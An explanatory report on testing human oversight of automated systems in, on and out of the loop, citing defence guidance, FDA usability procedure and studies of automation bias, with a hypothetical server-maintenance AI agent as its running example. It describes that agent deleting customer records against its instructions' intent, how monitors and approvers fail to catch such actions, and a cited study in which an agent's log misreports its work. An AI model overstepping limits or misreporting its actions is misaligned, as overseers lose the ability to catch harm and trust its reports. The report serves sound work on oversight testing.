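# Human-in-the-Loop, Human-on-the-Loop and Human-out-of-the-Loop Testing: Why Each Level of Oversight Needs Its Own Tests

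## The three levels of oversight and what a test must show at each

Engineers and policymakers usually distinguish three levels of human oversight for automated systems. With a *human in the loop*, the system proposes each action and carries it out only after a person, the approver, consents. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person, the supervisor, watches and can stop or correct it. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts with no person watching or able to step in at the time.

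Testing such a system means trying it out, in a laboratory or in something close to real use, to learn how often it goes wrong and what happens then. The level of oversight determines what can stop a mistake from causing harm, so a test that is adequate at one level can miss the main way that oversight fails at another.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can issue commands, not just write text) to maintain its servers. The agent restarts stalled services, installs updates, clears full disks and changes settings. It proposes 10,000 actions a month, and 10 of them would do harm, such as deleting data somebody still needs. Nobody knows beforehand which 10. The company could have an engineer approve each action, have an engineer watch a dashboard while the agent works, or let the agent work overnight alone. One engineer approving every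 action in a 160-hour working month would have to review one roughly every 58 seconds, and would see a harmful one about once every two working days.

The three definitions follow the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams. In the guidebook, a supervisor on the loop intervenes only when needed, such as for an exception or an anomaly, meaning a state or action outside what the system's makers intended it to encounter or do. One system may work at all three levels at different times. The guidebook covers military systems that act physically, such as vehicles, aircraft and weapons, and excludes business software and decision aids that do not. Applying the scheme to a server agent goes beyond that scope, but it looks safe because the question of who can stop a mistake applies whether or not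 a system acts physically.

### Where the terms come from

The loop terms have long been used in the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into the same three groups. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both while supervised by an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. The report quotes an earlier US Air Force forecast that people would increasingly be "on the loop", with the job of "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

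Human Rights Watch then drew its main line within the on-the-loop category. It counted as "fully autonomous" all out-of-the-loop weapons and any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that the person makes no practical difference. One case that worried it was the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The report quotes the military writer Peter W. Singer, who put the time for overriding it at half a second and added that few operators will challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Testers could check whether operators can use their formal veto in practice by presenting false targets and timing the responses.

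Two days after that report came out, on 21 November 2012, the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09. The current definitions come from the 2023 reissue, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which also requires review and testing. The directive defines its categories by the operator's role rather than by loops. A *semi-autonomous* weapon, once active, is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

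Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches "semi-autonomous" roughly to "in the loop" and "operator-supervised" most closely to "on the loop". The match is loose, partly because the semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which do everything on their own after the operator consents once at the start. The Pentagon's directive also treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, whereas the loop vocabulary puts them in a separate category. The directive's classification has some merit, because an operator-supervised weapon can still act autonomously if its supervisor falls asleep.

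The same machine can also fall under different levels of oversight depending on how its owners run it. Anduril, a defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. Yet in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive described an operator who still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which is a human in the loop. The South Korean SGR-1 sentry robot, from the earlier report, is a similar case. It could not fire without a human command, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. A tester therefore has to find out what the system does in actual use when the person does nothing, because the hardware and marketing are not enough to determine the level.

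The official terms may still change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the order dates from 5 June 2026 and puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

### Gates and switches

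"In the loop" and "on the loop" are spatial metaphors that don't clearly classify hard cases such as the C-RAM. A US Army publication describes a human operator who certifies the target, which sounds like a person in the loop, but Singer describes an operator who "really only exercises veto power", which sounds like a person on the loop. Both describe somebody at a console with almost no time.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the loop metaphor with a question about causes: would the system still produce its output if this person contributed nothing? If it would not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate, so they are always among the causes of the output. If it would, but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden the output, they are on the loop and work as a switch, and are among its causes only when they intervene.

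Suppose the server agent proposes deleting an old disk volume, and the engineer's screen offers two buttons, "approve" and "cancel". In one design, the agent waits for a click on "approve". In another, whose screen could look nearly identical, it goes ahead after sixty seconds unless somebody clicks "cancel". If the engineer is away from the screen, only the second design deletes the volume. Baum and Laux locate this difference between two neighbouring steps of an older, finer scale of automation. They argue that it changes the human's role in kind, although the scale presents it as just one more increment of machine authority.

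By this criterion, a mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine. An engineer who clicks "approve" ten thousand times a month without reading is still in the loop, because nothing would run without the clicks. The definition covers only what the output depends on, so the quality of the engineer's attention has to be measured separately. A supervisor who watches carefully and rightly never intervenes has no causal effect on those outputs, but she would have tried to stop a bad one. Both people leave the same record of 10,000 completed actions, and only a test that puts something bad in front of them could tell them apart.

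Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and is commonly read as requiring a human in the loop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Baum and Laux hold that oversight under Article 14 is a corrective role, which places the human on the loop. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene where needed, so as to reduce its risks substantially. The overseer stands outside the process that produces the decisions and need not take part in each one, whereas an approver is part of that process.

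Many readers will find this backwards, because an approver who reads each proposal and refuses the bad ones would ordinarily be said to oversee the agent. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but they worry that the roles conflict. Someone whose approvals keep the work moving has a reason to keep approving, and may lack the distance that criticism needs. Where nobody else is available to oversee, they suggest that a different person review the pattern across many decisions, or that the system be designed to reveal disagreements between the approver and an independent benchmark. They also think a well-run switch can protect people better than a perfunctory gate. A company could disagree with them about what to call its approver and still accept that having an approval step is evidence of how the system is built, but not of how many harmful proposals the step stops.

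Unlike the Pentagon's scheme, Baum and Laux's has no separate class for a human out of the loop. They count a person as on the loop even if that person only reviews the logs once a week, which they treat as oversight with a delay, or only set the system's limits in advance. Their example is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver cannot correct the braking while it happens, but a driver who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity has influenced it beforehand. This is a reasonable way to think about responsibility, but testing works better with a narrower definition, in which a person is on the loop only if they can still change the particular action. Baum and Laux observe that later review and advance limits work on the process as a whole and cannot correct an individual decision. If the server agent deletes a customer database at two in the morning, the engineer who reads the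 log on Friday can protect the next database, but was out of the loop for that deletion.

A level of oversight applies to a kind of decision, so a complicated system will have several. The same car may require the driver to confirm a lane change, choose its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brake without giving the driver a chance to intervene. The company in the example might well want approval for deletions but not for restarts, and it would then have two things to test.

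### One error, three last barriers

The Department of Defense gives test teams one recommendation for each level:

- In the loop, testing should concentrate on the user interface: does it convey the system's recommendations effectively, and does it let people make informed decisions?
- On the loop, testing should cover the system's ability to detect anomalies and alert people, and also the ability of those people to respond effectively.
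- Out of the loop, testing should establish that the system operates reliably and decides accurately without intervention, within the human's *commanded intent*. This means what the person who set the system going wanted done, including the limits on how.

It may not be obvious why a good tester wouldn't follow all of these instructions every time. Tracing one error through each level of oversight shows why the tests differ.

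Suppose a disk is filling up. The agent finds a large volume that no program has read for ninety days, concludes that it is left over from an old project, and decides to delete it. But the volume holds the only copy of some customer records. The agent makes this same mistake in every case that follows.

With a human in the loop, the mistake first appears as a proposed action on a screen: delete volume 14, unused, two terabytes. It does no harm unless the approver says yes, so the approver's judgement is the last barrier. That judgement depends on what the interface shows. If the screen shows the agent's word "unused" but not the fact that no backup exists, even a conscientious engineer has little to go on, which is why the advice is to test the interface. But approvers can still make bad decisions with a good interface. The Department of Defense acknowledges this elsewhere in its guidebook,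 in a discussion of missile defence. Putting a human at the controls may not secure human judgement there, because the time is so short that the operator may fail to respond effectively, trust the system blindly, or refuse to trust it. A test in the loop therefore has to measure what approvers decide as well as what the screen shows them.

With a human on the loop, the deletion has already begun by the time anyone could object. To save the records, a monitor has to detect that the deletion is unusual and an alert has to reach the supervisor, who must then notice it, work out what it means, find the right control and use it before the records are beyond recovery. Failure at any step is enough to lose them. The monitor may well be the weakest step, because the agent routinely clears unused volumes and this deletion may look like any other. A clear dashboard doesn't help if the monitor misses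 the deletion, and even a perfect monitor can't save the records if the deletion takes four seconds and the supervisor needs forty to respond.

When a human is out of the loop, only the system itself can stop a harmful decision from causing a loss, including through any limits its makers built in, such as a rule that blocks the deletion of a volume without a backup. The test has to show how often the agent makes harmful decisions and whether it follows the intent behind its instructions. For example, a person who tells an agent to "free up some space" also wants it to keep customer data, even if they don't say so. An agent that deletes customer records to free the space follows the wording of the instruction but not its intent.

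A little arithmetic shows how far apart the three quantities can lie. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the approver rejects. Let *d* be the share of harmful actions that set off an alert, and *r* the share of those alerts to which the supervisor responds correctly and in time. Leaving aside built-in limits, and any trouble that the supervisor happens to spot without an alert, the harm to expect from the server agent each month is:

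- in the loop, 10 × (1 − *c*)
- on the loop, 10 × (1 − *d* × *r*)
- out of the loop, 10

Suppose, for illustration, that *c*, *d* and *r* are all 0.8. The approver then lets through 2 harmful actions a month. The supervised system lets through 3.6, because *d* and *r* multiply to 0.64. The unattended agent carries out all 10, and reducing that to 2 would mean cutting its rate of harmful actions from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. A team that measured only *d*, even with an excellent result, would know nothing about *c* and would still need *r* to assess the supervised system. A team that tested only the agent could truthfully report that 99.9 per cent of its actions are harmless, but the company would still face ten harmful actions a month if it let the agent run unattended.

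The 10 appears in every formula, so evidence about the agent's own reliability is useful at every level. Evidence about the people overseeing it does not carry over in the same way. An approver's catch rate can't be used to predict how quickly a supervisor reacts to an alarm, and neither figure matters once nobody oversees the agent. A company that moves its agent from approval to supervision can keep its tests of the agent, but it needs new tests of the people.

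The levels may also call for different test environments. The Department of Defense expects that tests with a human in or on the loop will often need simulated or controlled settings, and that tests of unattended systems will often need more realistic and changeable ones, which its guidebook links to robustness in operation. The last-barrier argument supports this division. To learn what an approver does with a bad proposal, testers need to control which proposals the approver sees and know which are bad. Nobody is there to step in when an unattended agent meets something unexpected, so its test has to include the kinds of surprises it will meet in operation.

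### Planted errors, base rates and operating conditions

Tests at every level use *planted errors*, which are wrong recommendations or faults that testers insert on purpose to see whether anyone or anything catches them. The server agent makes only 10 harmful proposals a month, too few to learn much from quickly, and each one that goes uncaught does real damage. Testers know that a planted proposal is false, and they can make sure it deletes nothing if approved.

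The *base rate* is how often real problems occur among all cases in use. For the server agent it is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 per cent. A test with 50 planted errors among 100 proposals has a rate five hundred times as high. An engineer who expects every other proposal to be wrong will probably read more carefully than one who has seen nothing wrong for two days. The base rate also matters for alerts, because a monitor that rarely misfires on any one normal action still checks 9,990 of them a month and could misfire on each.

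The *operating conditions* are the stated range of places, tasks and circumstances in which the system is meant to work. For the server agent, they might be routine maintenance on the company's own machines, at ordinary load, with no migration under way. The Department of Defense advises testers to find where a system nears the limits of these conditions, or where its behaviour changes quickly, and to use the results to choose where to test in the real world. The figure of 10 harmful actions in 10,000 holds only inside the stated range. A weekend when the company moves half its servers to a new data centre falls outside that range, and the agent may then find many volumes that no program has read for ninety days.

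## Human in the loop: testing the interface

An approver can judge a proposal only from what the screen shows and whatever else there is time to look up. When the server agent proposes to delete volume 14, a test of the interface has four things to examine:

- the recommendation, which should identify the exact command and the machine it will run on
- the evidence and any uncertainty that appear with it, from which a competent engineer should be able to work out what the deletion would destroy
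- the controls, which should make it as easy to reject or change a proposal as to approve it
- the time allowed, about 58 seconds per proposal for a single engineer

A confidence figure can sway reviewers even when it tells them nothing about accuracy. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to review an AI system's true-or-false verdicts on factual claims, each with a certainty score. Participants accepted 63 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty and 47 per cent of those with low certainty, although the researchers had balanced correct and incorrect verdicts across the two levels. If the server agent's screen will show "95 per cent confident", testers should first check that about 95 per cent of such proposals are harmless.

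### The FDA's procedure, applied to the server agent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a detailed procedure for testing whether people can use medical devices without serious mistakes. It isn't binding and wasn't written for server maintenance, but most of it applies to an approval screen. The current version, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), replaced the 2016 edition in August 2026. The human factors firm Research Collective lists the changes as updated definitions, a revised section on documentation and the removal of a report template. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) confirms that the expectations for final testing are essentially the same, so the 2016 text is still a sound guide to the steps and sample sizes.

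Testers start by listing everything the user has to do. For one deletion, the approver must identify the volume, find out whether anything still uses it, check for a backup, decide, and enter the decision. For each task, the testers ask what mistakes the user could make, what might cause them, and what harm would follow.

They then identify the critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if the user does them wrongly or not at all. The FDA puts more weight on the severity of the harm than on its probability, because the probability of a user's mistake is very hard to estimate and many mistakes surprise the designers. Checking for a backup is a critical task, and rejecting a proposal can be one if the proposal is an urgent security update. Testers can search for critical tasks by taking each action and asking how it could go wrong (failure mode and effects analysis). They can also start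 from a disaster, such as lost customer records, and work back to the actions that could cause it (fault tree analysis).

The team next runs small early trials, which the FDA calls formative evaluations. A few engineers might try a mock-up of the approval screen and think aloud while the testers look for confusion. The designers fix the problems and the team tests again. Colleagues can take part at this stage, although they may know the product too well or hesitate to criticise it. If a team skips these trials and then finds design flaws in its final one, the FDA treats that final trial as formative.

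The final trial uses the finished interface, participants who represent the real users, and every critical task. The testers write down beforehand what counts as success. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour or so before the trial to allow for forgetting. They no longer think aloud, because real users don't do that at work. For the server agent, realistic conditions would include proposals arriving at the normal rate, the usual interruptions, and a few planted errors among the routine proposals. Participants should also be free to skim. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight of AI agents as spot-checking rather than full review, so a trial that made everyone study every proposal would make the interface seem more effective than it is.

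Testers record mistakes and "close calls", where a participant goes wrong but recovers in time, and ask the participant about each one afterwards. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of a device that goes back to its old settings without the user noticing. An approval screen could have the same fault if an engineer changes "delete" to "archive" and the command reverts to "delete" before they click "approve". The FDA prefers a redesign to a warning or more training, and expects a new test of whatever changed.

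The minimum sample is 15 people from each group of users. If database engineers approve proposals by day and general support staff do so at night, the test needs at least 30 people. The figure of 15 is based on a 2003 study by Faulkner, who had 60 people use a piece of software and then compared samples of different sizes. Samples of 5 people found 86 per cent of the known problems on average, but one such sample found only 55 per cent. Samples of 15 people found 97 per cent on average and never less than 90 per cent. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average only to 99 per cent.

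These averages can hide a less common fault. If a fault affects each user independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* users reveals it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A fault that affects one approver in ten has a 79 per cent chance of appearing in a trial of 15 people and a 96 per cent chance in a trial of 30. The FDA points out that real users differ too much for the formula to give a correct sample size. It adds that the trial is meant to find and explain faults in the interface, not to measure how often people make a particular mistake, so 15 flawless sessions don't establish a catch rate.

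### Measuring what the approver understood

An approver can make the correct choice by luck, so testers also want to know what the approver believed about the situation. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s for work on aircraft cockpits. Testers run a simulation, freeze it at moments the participant can't predict, blank the displays and ask what is there, what it means and what will happen next. For the server agent, they might ask "Which volume does this proposal affect?", "Does another copy of its data exist?" and "What will customers notice if you approve?"

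Testers then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation, not with what the approval screen showed. If the screen wrongly labels a volume "unused", an approver who correctly recalls that label has still misunderstood the situation and should lose the mark.

SAGAT depends on memory, so an approver who looks facts up when needed may score badly and still decide well. The pauses also interrupt the work, and a question about backups may prompt the participant to check backups for the rest of the session.

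Comprehension questions are simpler because testers can ask them after the task or while the screen is still visible. The FDA recommends open, neutral wording. "What would happen if you approved this?" is better than "Is there a backup?", which mentions something a busy approver might never have considered. Even a well-worded question shows only what people can work out when prompted, and they won't have that prompt at work.

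*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) combined comprehension questions with several other measures. Eighty unpaid volunteers acted as approvers for an office agent, 20 with each of four displays. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on proposals that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from raw invoice rows. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

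The simplest display gave a short description of the action. Others added the exact command, then the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The last display contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a single statement of what the action would do.

| Display | Wrong proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Comprehension | Median decision time | Workload (0–100) |
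|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, joined up | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Connecting them may also have helped, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the rate of wrong approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and call it exploratory.

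The short description was the worst display. People using it approved more than half of the wrong proposals, yet they decided fastest with it and found it least demanding, so a test that measured only decision time and workload would have favoured it. A quick decision may mean that the screen is clear, or that it gives people too little to think about. The workload figures come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, time pressure, frustration and other aspects of a task. Participants filled it in only once, at the end, so it can't show whether a particular proposal overloaded them.

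Time and workload still matter to a company that pays for the reviews. If the median times held for the server agent, 10,000 reviews a month would take about 45 hours with the short description and 92 hours with the joined-up display. Approvers would also turn down about 1,400 harmless proposals a month instead of 830, although that comparison is shaky because the experiment's base rate was 50 per cent.

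Hossain and colleagues also scored participants' confidence using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and somebody who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.210 with the short description and 0.143 with the joined-up display. Because the score is an average, it can look good even if people are confidently wrong about a few dangerous cases.

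Sessions in this experiment lasted about 20 minutes, too short to show what the work is like over months. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week. They commented after the conversations were over, so they were not approvers. The researchers studied the quality of the work rather than how many errors the tutors caught.

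The tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. In week nine the researchers gave them a new interface. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and a page for sharing interesting cases created some sense of community. But the tutors were still unsure whether their comments mattered, and they still had no shared idea of how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard, but somebody has to choose it. An approval test needs a standard too. Until the company decides whether a month-old backup is good enough to permit a deletion, testers can't mark either answer wrong.

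### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

In an influential 2021 experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct, although designers often hope that explanations will expose bad reasoning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews that result and a later meta-analysis, which found that AI advice improved people's performance but that explanations did not improve it further.

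Their own preregistered experiment had 240 people judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People rejected 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved overall accuracy mainly by making people agree more often with a system that was usually right.

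Overall accuracy would be even more misleading for the server agent, because a screen that led approvers to accept every proposal would still score 99.9 per cent. Testers should therefore report decisions on harmful and harmless proposals separately.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants how the AI had judged each car from its photographs alone and from its specifications alone. They chose the cars so that agreement between the two judgements did not indicate a correct answer. Participants who saw the separate judgements accepted correct advice more often, by about 5 points, but rejected wrong advice only 35.8 per cent of the time, down from 41.9 per cent. An approval screen could easily have the same effect if it showed three green ticks from three checks that all relied on the same outdated inventory.

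The fact-checking experiment gives a more reassuring result. Warren and colleagues put the source documents one click away from each verdict, and explanations then made no reliable difference to how often people accepted wrong verdicts (35.7 per cent overall). Explanations did reduce checking. Without one, 83 per cent of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55 and 57 per cent for the two kinds of explanation tested. People seem to have used the explanation in place of some of the reading. That did no measurable harm here, but it might if the explanation left out a crucial fact.

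### Evidence that the agent did not write

If the approval screen shows only the agent's own account of volume 14, that account will include any mistake the agent has made, and the reviewer won't be able to detect it, however carefully they read.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, saw a small case of this when they watched twelve employees of a technology firm use a web-browsing agent. One participant, who was ordering food, believed the agent's log when it listed three items in the basket, although the browser showed two. The researchers later built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another twelve people. These participants found errors faster, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent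 was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often cited the agent's "reasonable" process. The groups were small, but it is worth testing whether a display makes people more confident in wrong answers.

Testers can measure the problem by giving different approvers the same proposals with different access to independent evidence. For the server agent, one group could see only the agent's account. A second could see that account plus facts taken directly from the servers, such as the exact command, the programs that use the volume and the date of its last backup. A third should see the agent's account lengthened by about as much text as those facts add, so that testers can tell whether any benefit comes from the independent evidence or just from having more to read. Some accounts should be false, and others true but missing something crucial. Many should be accurate, so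 that testers can see whether the extra evidence makes approvers refuse good proposals.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes close to this design. Their fuller displays take their evidence from a recorder that logs the agent's actions and never uses the agent's description of them. But the displays with more independent evidence also had more information in total, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

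Testers should also record whether approvers open the evidence. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on links to outside sources, whereas about two-thirds of their own participants opened every document when the documents were in the same window. Approvers will probably not open a backup record that sits three menus away.

Independent evidence can be incomplete too. Volunteers in the approval experiment always saw correct statements, but the researchers' monitoring software detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations when tested separately. A trial should therefore include proposals whose backup record is missing. The screen should then show "backup status unknown", so testers can see whether approvers treat it as a reason to stop.

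Good evidence on a clear screen still doesn't guarantee a good decision. With the best display in that experiment, people answered 82 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly and approved 24 per cent of the wrong proposals. Those are separate averages, so we can't tell from them how often somebody understood a proposal and approved it anyway. The FDA describes a clearer case, in which several people testing a blood glucose meter skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They had read the warning and knew about the risk of infection, but said "that's just not how I do it". An engineer may likewise be able to explain that volume 14 has no backup and still approve its deletion, because the agent has been right all week and forty more proposals are waiting.

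## Human in the loop: testing whether approval catches errors

To measure how often approvers let harmful proposals through, testers have to plant errors and count how many the approvers accept. Comprehension questions can't show this. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often use the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest safety without evidence, and advises anyone who sees the phrase to ask what effect the human actually has.

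### The four outcomes of an approval

A proposal is either harmless or harmful, and the approver either accepts or rejects it.

| | Approver accepts | Approver rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless proposal | The work gets done | The company loses or delays useful work |
| Harmful proposal | The harm happens | The approver prevents the harm |

The catch rate *c* comes from the bottom row alone. The top row gives a false rejection rate *f*, the share of harmless proposals that the approver turns down. If *e* is the system's own error rate, then:

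- harmful actions that remain, per proposal = *e* × (1 − *c*)
- harmless actions lost, per proposal = (1 − *e*) × *f*

To combine missed errors and wrong rejections in one measure, the company has to put a cost on each. Suppose a share *e* of proposals is harmful, and the approver catches a share *c* of those and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the rest. If one harmful action costs *H* and one wrongly rejected proposal costs *K*, the expected cost per proposal is *e*(1 − *c*)*H* + (1 − *e*)*fK*, plus the cost of the review time. A test has to measure both *c* and *f*, because an approver who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

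With a catch rate of 80 per cent, the server company's engineer stops 8 of the 10 harmful actions each month. Suppose she also rejects 3 per cent of the harmless proposals, or about 300. Leaving review time aside, her approval step is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than about 37 times as much damage as a wrongly rejected proposal. Deleting a customer database plausibly does. But she makes about 302 wrong decisions a month, against 10 for the agent working alone, so a company that looked only at accuracy would conclude that it was better off without her.

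*Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* gives figures for the four outcomes. Doctors assessed cases of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, with suggestions from an AI system. In about 69 per cent of decisions, both the suggestion and the doctor were right. In 16 per cent, the doctor disregarded a correct suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. In 5 per cent, the doctor was right despite a wrong suggestion, and in the remaining 10 per cent or so, the doctor failed to correct a wrong suggestion. The doctors therefore caught roughly a third of the system's errors. But they also disregarded so many correct suggestions that only 74 per cent of their diagnoses were right, compared with about 85 per cent of the system's suggestions.

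### Why separate scores don't predict the result for the pair

It would be convenient to test the agent in a laboratory, test the engineers on an exam, and calculate how well they will do together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone describe an experiment that shows why this fails. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), they compare two of its tasks, in which the AI was equally accurate:

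| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Together, the human and the AI did worse than the AI alone on hotel reviews but better than either alone on birds, so averaging their separate scores could not predict both results. The combined result depends on whether people overrule the AI in the right cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at choosing when to trust the AI's advice.

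Their meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Against that same baseline, the combination did better when people alone outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46) and worse when the AI alone outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

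The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and drew on 420 papers. It found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

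An approver who can only accept or refuse a server agent's proposals can't add a harmful action, so these averages don't show that approval makes the agent more dangerous. Any loss has to come from refusing harmless proposals. The finding is still a bad sign for approval as agents improve, because an engineer who judges maintenance work less well than the agent may struggle to tell which proposals to refuse.

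How the company divides the work matters too. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a vehicle crossing mined terrain, where a person and an AI shared the tasks of classifying roads and choosing a route. They kept the technical performance of both constant and changed only the arrangement between them, for example by letting the person approve, veto or delegate. The results changed significantly, and did not always fall between those of the person alone and the AI alone. Even enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines changed how some arrangements compared with others.

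### Doctors who received wrong advice

Average performance can hide what happens when the advice is wrong, so some researchers insert errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

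Assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave average scores of 84.9 per cent to doctors with sound advice and 73.3 per cent to doctors with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5 per cent of the time with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. If the whole drop came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases fell by about 29 points.

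The effect on doctors who read the bad advice may have been larger than the trial measured, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how the doctors would have done unaided.

A second trial with the same format tested a remedy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher, though the interval was wide (1.4 to 13.9). The benefit may well have come from the other models' second opinion on each case, but the trial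 tested the two cues only together.

### Planting errors at a realistic rate

Errors in half of the cases are far above the server agent's base rate, and people miss more errors when errors are rare.

Breast cancer screening offers the best model for a realistic test. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in their work from about 0.3 per cent to 1 per cent, a change the researchers thought too small to affect behaviour. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read the same 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a laboratory session and missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

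The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than the base rate. But Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment with ordinary visual search that also points to rarity as the cause. People missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in half the trials, 16 per cent when they appeared in one trial in ten, and 30 per cent when they appeared in one in a hundred.

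If the server company's engineers behaved like the radiologists, a quick test with 50 per cent planted errors would predict that 1.2 of the 10 harmful actions get through each month, but the true number would be 3 or more. A test with fewer planted errors would give a better estimate but take longer. If twelve engineers shared the approvals, each would see about 833 proposals a month. Planting two errors per engineer each month would raise the base rate from 0.1 to about 0.34 per cent, an increase about as steep as the hospital's. At that rate, each engineer would take ten months to see 20 planted errors.

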